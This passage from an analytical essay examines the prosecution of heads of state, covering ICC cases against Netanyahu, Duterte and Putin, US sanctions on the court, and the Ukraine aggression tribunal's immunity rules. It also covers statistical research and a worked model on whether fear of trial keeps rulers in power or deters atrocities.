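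That month Netanyahu spent four days in Hungary, a member of the court. Hungary argued, much as Jordan had, that Israel had not waived his immunity, so Article 98 barred the court from asking for his arrest. The judges rejected this argument in July 2025 and referred Hungary to the Assembly. Hungary had announced during the visit that it would leave the court, but it withdrew its notice in May 2026.

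France had raised a similar doubt to Hungary's a few days after the warrant, suggesting that Netanyahu might be immune because Israel had not joined the court. If members as different as Jordan, Hungary and France doubt the 2019 ruling, it has not settled the law among the governments that have to apply it. The dispute over personal immunity would end if Netanyahu lost office, although Israel would presumably still refuse to surrender him.

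Members have also disagreed about flights through their airspace. In September 2025 Netanyahu took a roundabout route to New York that avoided several European countries. By July 2026 he was flying to Washington over Greece, Italy, France and Canada, according to Justice in Conflict's *Obligations, up in the Air* (2026). In September he crossed the same three European countries to address the UN General Assembly. He did not face arrest in New York because the United States is not a member. The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had promised during his campaign to arrest him but conceded that he had no power to do so.

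A French spokesman said that the Rome Statute imposes no obligations on a country when a state aircraft carrying a wanted passenger flies over it. The treaty refers to people "found" on a member's territory but does not define "territory". Its chapter on arrest has only one rule on overflights, which covers suspects already being flown to The Hague under guard.

Mark Kersten answers in Justice in Conflict that a state's territory includes its airspace, as the International Court of Justice held in 1986 and the ICC's own prosecutors have accepted. He adds that Canada and the European Union closed their airspace to Russian aircraft in 2022, so they can refuse passage when they want to. His second point is stronger. It would be a stretch to read the treaty as requiring France to force down a prime minister's plane, but a foreign government's aircraft needs permission to enter, and France chose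 to give it. Netanyahu avoided a route in 2025 that was open to him in 2026, and no change in the treaty explains the difference.

### Duterte

The Philippines arrested Rodrigo Duterte even though it had much weaker obligations to the court than Mongolia or Hungary did, having left in 2019. Its president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had won the 2022 election in alliance with Duterte's daughter Sara, and in January 2024 he said he would not help the court's investigation. Sara Duterte left the cabinet that June. In November, Marcos's executive secretary said the government would feel obliged to honour a request that came through Interpol. Later that month, Sara Duterte said she had arranged for someone to kill Marcos if she herself were killed. The lower house impeached her in February 2025, and police arrested her father five weeks later.

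The judges issued the warrant for Rodrigo Duterte in secret on 7 March 2025 and made it public on the day of his arrest, according to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026). He was in the court's custody the next day. Secrecy matters in such arrests because a suspect who knows of a warrant can stay with his protectors, as Putin does. A year earlier, even a secret warrant would probably have failed, because Marcos was still refusing to help the court.

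In November 2025 appeals judges rejected Duterte's request to be released because of his age and health. On 23 April 2026 a pre-trial panel unanimously confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity. They cover killings while he was mayor of Davao City, where prosecutors say he founded and led a death squad, and two sets of killings during his presidency. ABC News reports that the charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders, which prosecutors call a sample of a much higher toll. Police count more than 6,000 deaths in the drug war during his presidency, and human rights groups put the number at up to 30,000. Prosecutors allege indirect co-perpetration, meaning that he shared a plan with others and carried it out through subordinates, which is related to the theory Peru's judges used against Fujimori.

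Duterte's trial is under way and is expected to continue into 2027, according to Xinhua's *Former Philippine President Duterte pleads not guilty at ICC trial* (2026). Prosecutors plan to call between 70 and 100 witnesses, many of them under protective measures. Because Duterte is 81, the judges will set the sitting hours day by day and have the detention centre's doctor monitor his health. Milošević died before his judges reached a verdict, and Duterte could also die before his trial ends.

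The only other former national leader to stand trial at the court was Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast. He refused to accept defeat in the 2010 election, and his rival's forces captured him the next April with French and UN support. The judges acquitted him in 2019, so the ICC has never convicted a head of state or government. Both men came into its custody while a political rival governed their country.

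### Sanctions and withdrawals

The United States has tried to deter the court from prosecuting Americans and citizens of US allies. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on ICC officials. His administration first sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, and then judges including Nicolas Guillou, who helped issue the Netanyahu warrant and is now one of Duterte's three trial judges. In August 2026 it also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane.

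On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court (ICC). "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, according to The National's *US sanctions entire ICC for first time in Trump escalation* (2026). The Treasury allowed transactions the court needs to operate to continue for 180 days, until about April 2027. The State Department described this as time for member states to make progress on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Human Rights Watch calls it an ultimatum that would in effect let the Trump administration decide whom the court can prosecute.

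Sanctions threaten a court's bank accounts and suppliers more than its legal powers. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026), which draws on reports by other outlets, says the court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance. Japan, the largest contributor, has paid its dues early. Diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money. According to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026), the members also moved their annual Assembly from New York to The Hague, partly because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants out.

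Seven countries decided to leave the court in the year to November 2026: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan. The first three had announced their exits in September 2025, and Human Rights Watch cautions that American pressure does not explain every case. Tajikistan's decision also came after it had twice failed to arrest Putin. Russia, too, wants to weaken the court. In a joint declaration in November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders expressed concern for the immunity of state officials and said that such courts should not "abuse their jurisdiction".

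Some members have considered concessions, including ending the court's power to prosecute serving heads of state. The United States reasonably complains that it never agreed to the court's jurisdiction over its citizens, although a state can ordinarily try foreigners for crimes on its own territory, and members have passed that power to the court. Exempting serving leaders would go well beyond that complaint, because it would also protect the leaders of states that did consent. It would stop the case against Putin while he stayed in office. An amendment needs votes from two-thirds of members and would normally take effect only after seven-eighths had ratified it. Infokava cites an estimate that a vote could not come before December 2027.

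Eight governments, including France and Italy, issued a joint statement backing the court on the day of the October sanctions, as JNS's *US sanctions entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* reports. Two weeks earlier, both countries had been on Netanyahu's route to New York. It is easier for a government to issue a statement of support than to refuse passage to an ally of the United States.

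### The removal of the prosecutor

The court also lost its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in July 2026, for a different reason. A woman on his staff had accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied, and he had been on leave since May 2025. On 24 July the Assembly removed him for "serious misconduct and serious breach of duty", according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which urged governments to protect the court's independence and ensure a safe workplace for its staff.

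Netanyahu has claimed that Khan sought the warrant to save himself from the allegations, and some of Khan's defenders have suspected that opponents of the case were behind the allegations. But three judges examined the evidence for the Netanyahu warrant and issued it unanimously, so it does not depend on Khan's motives. Nor do American sanctions make the findings against Khan political, since the court's own member states removed him. His removal still leaves the court without an elected prosecutor when it faces the sanctions deadline, because the member states will not elect his successor until December 2027.

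### A special tribunal for Ukraine

The ICC's warrant for Putin concerns the deportation of children. Even with a prosecutor and willing member states, the court could not try him for starting the war. Siegle explains in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* that the treaty's rules on aggression exclude acts by citizens of non-members such as Russia. Ukraine and the Council of Europe therefore agreed on 25 June 2025 to set up a separate tribunal, which 36 states and the European Union now support.

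Under Article 4 of the tribunal's statute, holding office as a head of state does not relieve anyone of responsibility or reduce his punishment, and an amnesty does not bar prosecution. But under Article 23(5), if a prosecutor indicts a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister, the judge may not confirm the indictment and must suspend the case until the accused leaves office or his state waives immunity. Until then, the prosecutor may not take "measures of constraint" against the accused.

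In *Responsibility Affirmed, Trial Deferred*, Dere (2026) argues that Articles 4 and 23(5) are consistent because Article 4 concerns the office a person held when he committed the crime, while Article 23(5) concerns the office he holds when the case reaches court. Together they remove functional immunity but keep personal immunity. The distinction is sound, but it does not answer the complaint that a tribunal created to try people with "the greatest responsibility" has to wait to try the three most obvious suspects on each side of its list.

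Ukraine's negotiator Anton Korynevych told the Institute for War and Peace Reporting that Ukraine had opposed any immunities from the outset, but some partners disagreed. In 2024 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had also called for a tribunal without personal immunities (Uribe Bustamante 2026, *Rethinking Personal Immunities before International Courts*). McInnes (2025), in *The Strongman's Clause*, traces the immunity clause to a paper that Germany and the United States wrote together, and accepts that there would have been no tribunal without it.

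The legal dispute is about whether the Special Tribunal is an international court or should be treated like a national one. Its jurisdiction comes from Ukraine's right to try crimes on its own territory, and a Ukrainian court could not try a serving Russian president. Quénivet (2026), in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities*, concludes that the drafters rightly treated it like a foreign national court. McInnes thinks it has a claim to be international, partly because it has an immunity clause, which she argues would otherwise be irrelevant. But foreign officials' immunity matters most in national courts, so the clause suggests the opposite. The 2019 Jordan judgment supports her position better. If customary law does not protect heads of state before international courts, and several dozen governments can create such a court, the clause was unnecessary.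 The governments that created the tribunal evidently did not want to rely on that reasoning.

McInnes is more persuasive on the practical effect. She argues that a trial deferred until an entrenched ruler leaves office may never take place. Putin is 74, and his 2020 changes to the constitution allow him to remain president until 2036. There is no time limit for prosecuting aggression, according to The Independent, but the tribunal may not last. Under the agreement published by the Council of Europe, it closes if the parties cannot fund the next twelve months. A successor body would take over some of its work.

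The tribunal can try defendants in their absence, though they may demand a new trial if they are later caught. While Putin holds office, this power is useful only against people other than the president, prime minister and foreign minister, such as defence ministers and generals. A prosecutor could still prepare an indictment of Putin and hold it until he lost power, but unlike the charges against Milošević, it would not yet have a judge's approval or an arrest warrant.

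## How often rulers are tried, and whether loss of power decides it

The statute of Ukraine's special tribunal makes prosecutors wait until Putin leaves office, which writes into law the familiar pattern of trying rulers only after they lose power. Individual cases cannot show how strong that pattern is, because anyone can list a dozen rulers who fell and then went on trial. Researchers have therefore tried to count how often leaders are tried. Their figures all show that such trials have become much more frequent since 1990, and that most former rulers still never face a court. It is harder to tell from these figures whether losing power decides which rulers are tried.

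### Counts of leaders charged and convicted

Lutz and Reiger (2009), in *Prosecuting Heads of State*, found that at least 67 heads of state or government had been criminally charged since 1990 for misconduct in office, compared with only a handful before. They counted current and former leaders, and charges in both national courts and international tribunals. They counted only formal charges, to limit the list to cases in which officials meant to prosecute, which excludes most of the complaints that victims filed in Belgium against rulers such as Castro and Kagame. The publisher's page for the book gives a slightly lower figure, 65 leaders "legitimately prosecuted". Legitimacy is a matter of judgement, and it matters here because some governments charge their predecessors simply to get rid of them.

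In *It's Actually Common to Indict Leaders of Democracies* (Foreign Policy, 2023), Ahn, Benson and colleagues counted at least 78 leaders indicted since 2000. They looked only at the 143 countries and territories that Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, classed as free or partly free. The 78 include leaders who were acquitted or whose charges were dropped. The leaders came from 53 countries, so the other 90 had not indicted a leader in more than twenty years.

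On the Media's *Democracies prosecuted their presidents* reports a much larger number from the political scientist John Tures, who found 243 indictments of current and former leaders by their own governments over roughly fifty years. He covered a longer period than Foreign Policy, and one leader can face several indictments, as Trump did.

Convictions are rarer than charges. In *Convicting Politicians for Corruption*, Da Ros and Gehrke (2024) introduced a data set, Heads of Government Convicted of Crimes, which covers 1946 to 2020. According to their *Supplementary Material*, it contains 2,146 leaders from 173 countries, each of whom governed for at least a year. They counted a conviction only if a civilian court in the leader's own country passed sentence. The data therefore leave out Habré and Taylor, whom courts elsewhere convicted, and Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, whom soldiers shot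 in 1989 after a military trial of about an hour. Manuel Noriega is included because Panamanian courts sentenced him over the murders of political rivals, but his American and French convictions do not count. A conviction stays in the data even if another court overturns it or a president grants a pardon.

Da Ros and Gehrke found no corruption convictions before 1970, one each in the 1970s and 1980s, eight in the 1990s, 14 in the 2000s and 31 in the 2010s. These 55 leaders are less than 3% of the 2,146 studied. The share of leaders convicted of corruption or other crimes, such as political violence or plotting a coup, rose from 2% in the mid-1990s to 9% in 2020. The 2020 figure probably understates how many recently departed leaders will eventually be convicted, because corruption convictions came a median of 5.5 years after a leader left office.

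### The rulers who fell and were never tried

Before courts began to convict fallen rulers, their successors killed or imprisoned many of them, and others went into exile. Archigos, a data set that Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza built, covers the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and later updates extend it. Da Ros and Gehrke used it to calculate the chance that a leader would meet one of these fates within a year of leaving office. It was more than 30% between 1960 and 1980 and 12% between 2000 and 2015. Archigos does not distinguish a prison sentence after a fair trial from detention on a general's orders, but Da Ros and Gehrke think that imprisonment so soon after a fall is more likely to be arbitrary.

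Rulers lost power in every one of these decades, so loss of power cannot explain why convictions multiplied after 1990. Da Ros and Gehrke suggest other possible causes, including more independent prosecutors, new anti-corruption treaties and pressure from citizens. In 1965, whoever deposed a president decided what happened to him and rarely used a court. By 2015, a deposed president's risk of being shot had fallen and indictment had become more likely.

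Only 23% of countries that became democracies between 1885 and 2004 charged former leaders afterwards, according to the political scientists Long, Wack and Menaldo in The Conversation's *Why many countries have prosecuted former leaders*. Because the percentage is of countries, one that charged a single minor figure presumably counts the same as Argentina. Some countries had nobody to charge because the dictator was dead. In several cases the transition depended on not prosecuting the old rulers. South Africa's white government, for instance, negotiated protection from prosecution for its members before handing over power.

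Kim and Bahry (2021), in *Executive Turnover and the Investigation of Former Leaders in New Democracies*, found that 35% of the elected presidents and prime ministers who left office in new democracies between 1970 and 2011 later faced an investigation for malfeasance, which is a much lower bar than a charge or a conviction. Investigations were more likely when there was strong evidence against the leader personally, but also when the courts lacked independence. Former prime ministers were less likely to be investigated if their own party was in government. Former presidents had no such protection, perhaps because a new president can see a popular predecessor from the same party as a rival.

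Loss of power is therefore not enough to bring a ruler to court. Suharto of Indonesia and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti both faced prosecution after they fell, for allegedly embezzling millions, but neither was convicted. However, the percentages exaggerate how many rulers escape justice, because many former leaders committed no serious crime. Nobody has a reliable list of those who did, so the share of guilty rulers who go on trial, the figure that matters most for accountability, is unknown.

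### Twelve leaders

The table compares twelve leaders. "Charged" means the first indictment, arrest warrant or equivalent in each leader's most important proceedings. "Custody" includes arrest abroad and house arrest. Intervals are in completed years and months.

| Leader | Charged | Left office | Entered custody | Charge relative to leaving office | From leaving office to custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
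| Khieu Samphan | Nov 2007 | Jan 1979 | Nov 2007 | 28 y 10 m after | 28 y 10 m |
| Pinochet | Oct 1998 | Mar 1990 | Oct 1998 | 8 y 7 m after | 8 y 7 m |
| Habré | Feb 2000 | Dec 1990 | Jun 2013 | 9 y 2 m after | 22 y 6 m |
| Fujimori | Sep 2001 | Nov 2000 | Nov 2005 (Chile) | 9 m after | 4 y 11 m |
| Milošević | May 1999 | Oct 2000 | Apr 2001 | 1 y 4 m before | 5 m |
| Taylor | Mar 2003 | Aug 2003 | Mar 2006 | 5 m before | 2 y 7 m |
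| Al-Bashir | Mar 2009 | Apr 2019 | Apr 2019 (Sudan) | 10 y 1 m before | Same day |
| Thaçi | Oct 2020 | Nov 2020 | Nov 2020 | 10 days before | Same day |
| Bolsonaro | Feb 2025 | Jan 2023 | Aug 2025 (house arrest) | 2 y 1 m after | 2 y 7 m |
| Duterte | Mar 2025 | Jun 2022 | Mar 2025 | 2 y 8 m after | 2 y 8 m |
| Yoon | Jan 2025 | Apr 2025 | Jan 2025 | 2 m before | 2 m before leaving |
| Netanyahu | Nov 2019 | Jun 2021 (returned Dec 2022) | None | 1 y 6 m before | None |

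Six of the twelve faced charges while still in office, but only Yoon entered custody before leaving it, a month after the National Assembly suspended his powers. In this group, custody followed loss of office much more consistently than charges did. Among the eleven who entered custody, the median interval after leaving office was two years and seven months, but Yoon was arrested before his removal and another leader entered custody almost 29 years after leaving office.

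The five rulers charged in office who later entered custody did so within two years and seven months of losing power. The six charged only afterwards took at least that long. This fits the pattern of Milošević and Taylor, but twelve famous cases are too few to show that an early charge leads to faster custody. Everyone in the table was charged, so it cannot show how often fallen rulers go free.

### Problems with the inference

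The most basic problem is that some data sets include only leaders convicted after they held office, so they cannot show that convictions come after office. BridgeGap's *Heads of Government Convicted of Crimes*, which describes the data set of the same name, says that a leader must have been convicted "after holding office". Da Ros and Gehrke explained that they concentrated on former leaders because most constitutions protect a leader in power, and the leader often influences who becomes attorney general. They recorded one exception. Pakistan's Supreme Court convicted Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gillani of contempt in 2012, while he was in office, for refusing to reopen a corruption case against the president, and removed him about two months later. Researchers looking for convictions of former leaders may easily miss other cases like his.

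*Accountability by numbers*, a paper on trials and other measures against members of fallen regimes from 1946 to 2016, starts from a similar premise, that a regime's leaders must be out of power before trials can take place. This is reasonable for a study of what follows a dictatorship, but it would be circular to cite the paper's data as proof of the premise. Rulers who died in office, such as Franco, are the strongest evidence that holding power protects a ruler from trial, but any count that begins when a leader leaves power omits them.

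The number of trials after office also overstates the effect of losing power, because leaders spend more years out of office than in it. Da Ros and Gehrke's yearly data follow each leader from leaving office until death, for about ten years on average. If leaders governed for five years on average and courts ignored whether they were in power, about two-thirds of convictions would still come after office. The one conviction in office is far below the remaining third, but the way the data were collected makes that comparison unreliable.

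Crimes also take time to come to light. If a president takes a bribe in the last year of a four-year term, and investigators need three years to trace the money, he will face charges after leaving office even if prosecutors are fearless. This probably explains much of the lag in corruption cases, but much less of the lag in cases over widely known killings. An official Chilean commission reported on the murders under Pinochet in 1991, seven years before a judge in Santiago accepted a case against him. The time it takes to uncover crimes can also depend on whether the ruler is still in power. Investigators found the files of Habré's political police only because his government had fallen.

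A prosecution can also cause a ruler to lose office. Around 2018, Foreign Policy's *Corruption is galvanizing the world's voters* counted 21 countries where corruption allegations had brought down a leader in the previous five years, through resignation, a vote of no confidence or impeachment. Thaçi resigned on the day his indictment became public. In other cases one event caused both outcomes. Yoon's declaration of martial law led to his removal and his prosecution, so his removal does not fully explain his trial. But charges alone did little to Al-Bashir, who ruled for ten years after the first warrant before his own generals overthrew him.

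### Close elections as a test

Comparing politicians who narrowly won an election with those who narrowly lost avoids several of these problems. When a few votes decide the result, winners and losers should be similar on average, including in how guilty they are. If the candidates were already facing charges, slow discovery of their crimes cannot explain a difference in how their cases end.

Lambais and Sigstad (2023), in *Judicial subversion*, studied Brazilian candidates for mayor who faced charges of misconduct. Those who narrowly won were 65% less likely to be convicted than those who narrowly lost. Politicians in Brazil play no direct part in judges' careers, so the result suggests that formal independence does not fully protect courts from influence. The effect came mainly from districts with few judges and from judges with less secure careers.

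The Brazilian result leaves open whether the benefit comes from office or from power, because a new mayor gains both. *Do Politicians in Power Receive Special Treatment in Courts?* (Poblete-Cazenave, 2023) separates the two more clearly by comparing Indian politicians with pending criminal cases who barely won or barely lost their elections. Winning made a favourable outcome more likely only for members of the ruling party, even though opposition winners held the same kind of seat.

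These studies are the best causal evidence that power protects defendants, but they concern mayors and local legislators. A president has more ways to obstruct a case than a mayor but also faces more journalists and higher-ranking judges. Da Ros and Gehrke cite Brazilian research in which federal officials had lower conviction rates than local ones. That fits the view that protection grows with rank, although federal officials may just have better lawyers.

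### When power and office come apart

For national rulers, the closest equivalent to the Indian comparison is *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014), which examines transitions to democracy from 1875 to 2004. The outgoing dictators had all given up office but kept different amounts of influence. Those who left behind a constitution of their own making were less likely to be severely punished, and the result held under a statistical technique meant to isolate the constitution's effect from these dictators' other advantages. Loss of office alone can't explain the difference, since they had all lost it. But part of a constitution's effect is legal, through amnesties or guaranteed seats, so "power" in this study includes rules that a departing ruler wrote for himself.

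A former ruler's arrest may follow the loss of his remaining protection more closely than his departure from office. Pinochet was arrested eight years and seven months after leaving the presidency, but seven months after giving up command of the army in March 1998. Duterte was arrested two years and eight months after leaving office, but less than nine months after his daughter left Marcos's cabinet in June 2024. Habré was in custody 15 months after the Senegalese president who had sheltered him lost an election.

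These shorter intervals support the argument from power less than they seem to. A powerful man has many protectors, and a researcher who knows the date of the arrest can usually find one who deserted him shortly before it. The interval was long for Khieu Samphan, who remained free for almost nine years even after he surrendered to the Cambodian government in December 1998. Ahn and colleagues offer a sounder approach. They observe that in countries with powerful armies, leaders who fall out with the generals are more vulnerable to prosecution, and a researcher can record such a break before anyone knows whether an arrest will follow.

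### A narrower claim

The original argument was that rulers command the state's forces, so nobody can try them until they lose power. The evidence supports a weaker version:

- A ruler rarely enters custody while he can command, dismiss or outvote the people who would have to arrest and judge him.
- Charges often come earlier, especially from courts he does not control, and a trial can begin while he is free.
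- Once he loses that control, a trial becomes possible but remains unlikely. It depends on the evidence, and on what the people who now control the police want.

This version does not mention office, and evidence could prove it wrong. A leader would be a counterexample if police arrested him while he could still replace the chief prosecutor, count on the army and block his own removal in the legislature. None of the twelve leaders in the table is one.

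Nobody appears to have looked for such cases systematically. *Prosecuting the powerful* (Gunitsky, Sinanoglu and Jafarov, 2025) describes a new data set of leaders prosecuted by their own governments, but its purpose is to study how prosecutions affect democracies. Sotola and colleagues are using another data set, on corruption cases, to study political instability. Lopez and Dancy (2026) have the most extensive data on human rights prosecutions in domestic courts, but it covers government officials in general. A proper test would follow every leader year by year, in and out of office, and record their control over prosecutors, soldiers and legislators alongside any charge or arrest. Until someone does this, the close elections in Brazil and India are better evidence that power shields defendants than any count of fallen presidents.

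## How the prospect of trial changes what rulers do

Rulers watch what happens to other rulers who fall. A ruler who expects to stand trial after leaving office may order fewer killings, which is the main practical argument for prosecuting his predecessors. But if he has already ordered killings, expecting a trial gives him a reason to stay in power.

### A worked example

Suppose a dictator who has ordered massacres faces an uprising and must decide whether to fight or go into exile. The numbers here are invented, and the values measure how good or bad he thinks each outcome would be. If he fights, he has a 60% chance of keeping power, which is worth 10 to him, and a 40% chance of losing and going on trial, which is worth −20. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Quiet retirement abroad is worth 2, but he may still end up on trial, again at −20. If the probability of that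 is p, leaving is worth 2(1 − p) − 20p, or 2 − 22p.

When the risk of trial is 5%, leaving is worth 0.9 to the ruler, and he goes. When it is 30%, leaving is worth −4.6, and he fights. He switches from leaving to fighting at a risk of 4/22, or about 18%. A ruler may therefore refuse exile even if he thinks his hosts would probably protect him.

With the same numbers, the risk of trial can also deter crimes. Suppose that he had ordered no massacres but faced the same uprising, and that the rebels would treat him just as harshly if he fought and lost. He could then retire abroad without risk, for a payoff of 2. Having ordered the massacres therefore lowers his payoff by 1.1 when the risk of trial is 5% and by 4 when it is 30%, so the higher risk gives him a stronger reason not to order them. But above 18% he would stay rather than go into exile, so the loss remains at 4 and, in this example,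 raising the risk of trial in exile any further deters no additional crimes.

The example leaves out several factors. Massacres may improve a ruler's chance of keeping power, which is often why he orders them. Defeat may mean death rather than a trial. If he rates death at −40, fighting is worth −10, and he would leave even if leaving carried a 50% risk of trial. If his chance of winning were above 73%, he would stay even if exile were perfectly safe, so no promise could persuade him to go. He also does not decide alone. Generals who expect to be tried may stop him from leaving or arrest him, as al-Bashir's did.

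### What happens to rulers who fall

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, followed 2,130 leaders who governed 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, and recorded their fates in the year after they lost office. About 8% of those who left under their country's own rules, for example after losing an election, suffered exile, prison or death. Among those removed by a coup, a revolt or other irregular means, the figure was 80%: 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% were killed by their enemies. Africa has been especially dangerous for former rulers. According to Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016), 23% of the sub-Saharan rulers who had lost power since the end of the Cold War went into exile, about 8% went to jail, and 5% were dead.

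Fear of punishment after losing power can prolong wars. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) compared democracies, dictatorships and regimes that mix features of both. Leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and be punished further whether they lost a war narrowly or disastrously. Since a moderate defeat would not protect them, they kept fighting in the hope of a recovery. Wars that such regimes were losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides. Goemans also used this reasoning to explain why German and Russian leaders continued the First World War after they realized they were losing it. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans 2010) argued that, conversely, leaders make concessions more readily when losing office has milder consequences.

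Most of these leaders feared their successors at home, and exile put them out of their successors' reach. They had little to fear from foreign judges.

### Exile after Pinochet's arrest

Idi Amin of Uganda fled in 1979 and lived in Saudi Arabia until his death. Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti went to the French Riviera, and Ferdinand Marcos Sr. of the Philippines went to Hawaii. Pinochet's arrest in 1998 cast doubt on whether exile was still safe. Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that leaders who had presided over atrocities used to go into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders, but are now about six times less likely to do so.

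*The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014), an early version of the study, treats each year of each leader's rule from 1960 to 2010 as one observation. It counts a leader as culpable once state forces have begun a campaign that deliberately kills at least 1,000 noncombatants. It then compares culpable leaders with others before and after 1998, controlling for the intensity of any war, attempted revolutions, democracy and how closely the leader sided with the West.

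*Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Escriba-Folch and Krcmaric 2017) reports that leaders without atrocities to answer for still go into exile as often as before. A general decline in exile therefore cannot explain why leaders responsible for atrocities now do so less often. It is harder to say which event made the difference, because Pinochet's arrest and the adoption of the International Criminal Court's treaty both came in 1998. Krcmaric stresses the arrest because the court depends on states to seize people. He argues that a host gains little from sheltering a fallen ruler, so modest foreign pressure is enough to make it give him up, as Nigeria did with Charles Taylor.

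Some hosts can resist the pressure. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), Krcmaric named Assad among the rulers who preferred clinging to power to exile. Assad held on for six more years, but in December 2024 he fled to Russia, which has no wish to please Western prosecutors. Hasina had fled to India four months earlier. The sixfold difference may therefore reflect a period when most available hosts cared what Washington and European capitals thought, and it could shrink if fewer do.

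Governments still find exile useful. Krcmaric recalls in *I'll Be Back?* that John Bolton, then President Trump's national security adviser, hoped Maduro would defuse the Venezuelan crisis by accepting a comfortable retirement abroad. American prosecutors charged Maduro in 2020, which must have made the offer less attractive. *I'll Be Back?* also presents evidence from an original data set that exiled leaders can destabilize their home countries and so contribute to renewed conflict.

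### Dictators whose neighbours hold trials

A country usually puts a dictator on trial only after he has lost power, so its own trials cannot show whether the prospect of trial kept him in office. In *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015), Escriba-Folch and Wright avoided this problem by studying whether dictatorships were less likely to become democracies when neighbouring countries prosecuted officials for human rights abuses. They found this effect only in personalist dictatorships, in which power rests with one man rather than a party or an army.

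Escriba-Folch and Wright explain the difference between personalist rulers and other dictators by what each can keep after leaving power. A strong party may win the next election, and an undefeated army can frighten the next government, as Pinochet's did. A personalist ruler has neither. Albertus and Menaldo's finding about dictators who left behind their own constitutions supports this explanation. Escriba-Folch and Wright's earlier summary, *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?* (2011), reports that trials nearby had no measurable effect on whether one dictatorship replaced another. Their theory predicts this, because former dictators are mostly tried by democracies.

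*Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) reports on Monika Nalepa and Emilia Powell's study of the International Criminal Court. They concluded that a dictator guilty of atrocities has almost no chance of resigning if the court is strong, however many civilians his opponents have killed.

Some dictators may gain from exposing themselves to prosecution. James Hollyer argued in The Monkey Cage (2011) that an autocrat who accepts a human rights treaty makes losing power more dangerous for himself, which convinces his opponents that he will fight to keep it, and they may then give up. Others join the International Criminal Court because they expect it to prosecute someone else. *The Politics of Punishment* finds that dictators are most likely to join when they face strong domestic rivals, and that incumbents have used the court's investigations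 against those rivals.

### Civil wars and the International Criminal Court

Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, studied wars between governments and rebels in 48 countries during the International Criminal Court's first eleven years. She found no evidence that the court's examinations, investigations or warrants helped to end the wars. Its involvement made wars longer where leaders had little reason to fear punishment at home, but made little difference where they did fear it, because the court has no death penalty and treats its prisoners far better than most victorious enemies would.

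Her example of the first situation is Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group. Uganda's president offered the group's leaders an amnesty in 2006, but the court replied that Uganda was still obliged to arrest them. In April 2008 Kony stayed away from the signing of a peace agreement because he feared arrest. In Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (2025), Prorok describes the opposite case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander. In 2013, when fighting within his own movement threatened his life, he walked into the American embassy in Rwanda and asked to go to The Hague. His choice resembles that of the dictator in the example who rates defeat at −40.

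One objection to Prorok's result is that prosecutors choose the worst wars, which may be hard to end anyway. That could explain why investigated wars last longer in general, but it explains less well why the effect appears only where leaders feel safe at home.

### Whether the threat deters crimes

Deterrence is difficult to measure because nobody can count the massacres that rulers decided not to commit. Sikkink and Kim (2009), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions*, compared 100 countries that had recently emerged from dictatorship or war. Those that prosecuted officials for human rights violations had less repression afterwards than those that did not.

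Krcmaric objects that this sample contains only countries where a transition had already happened, so it leaves out dictators whom the trials kept in power. The objection is right, and it also resolves much of the apparent conflict with Escriba-Folch and Wright, who studied countries that were still dictatorships. A greater risk of punishment for repression can lead new democracies to torture less and some dictators in neighboring countries to hold on to power for longer.

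Krcmaric found a larger deterrent effect in his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), where leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. He attributes the fall to leaders' wish to keep exile open in case they need it. This comparison between two periods is weaker evidence than his finding on exile, which uses innocent leaders as a control group. The Cold War had ended not long before 1998, and atrocities may have fallen partly because superpowers had stopped arming many of the governments that killed the most people.

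Most of the studies of the International Criminal Court that Prorok reviews suggest that it deters abuses. A 2016 cross-country study by Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found that both governments and rebels killed fewer civilians after the court began examinations, investigations or prosecutions. Joining the court was also associated with better conduct, especially where governments faced pressure at home or abroad. Courtney Hillebrecht found that violence against civilians in Libya dropped after the court acted there in 2011. Of two less encouraging studies from 2023, one found that the court deters rebels better than governments, and the other that it does not seem to prevent sexual violence. The first finding matters more for heads of state, who have the best means of resisting arrest.

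Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri made the sceptical case in 2003, after reviewing 32 civil wars since 1989. They argued that trials rarely deterred atrocities and that trials threatening powerful groups gave those groups a reason to wreck a peace settlement. They thought governments should first strike bargains that powerful people will accept, including amnesties if necessary, and then build courts that can enforce the law. Their review came too early to include most of the court's work, and the later statistical studies count against their claim about deterrence. Prorok's and Krcmaric's findings support their warning about settlements.

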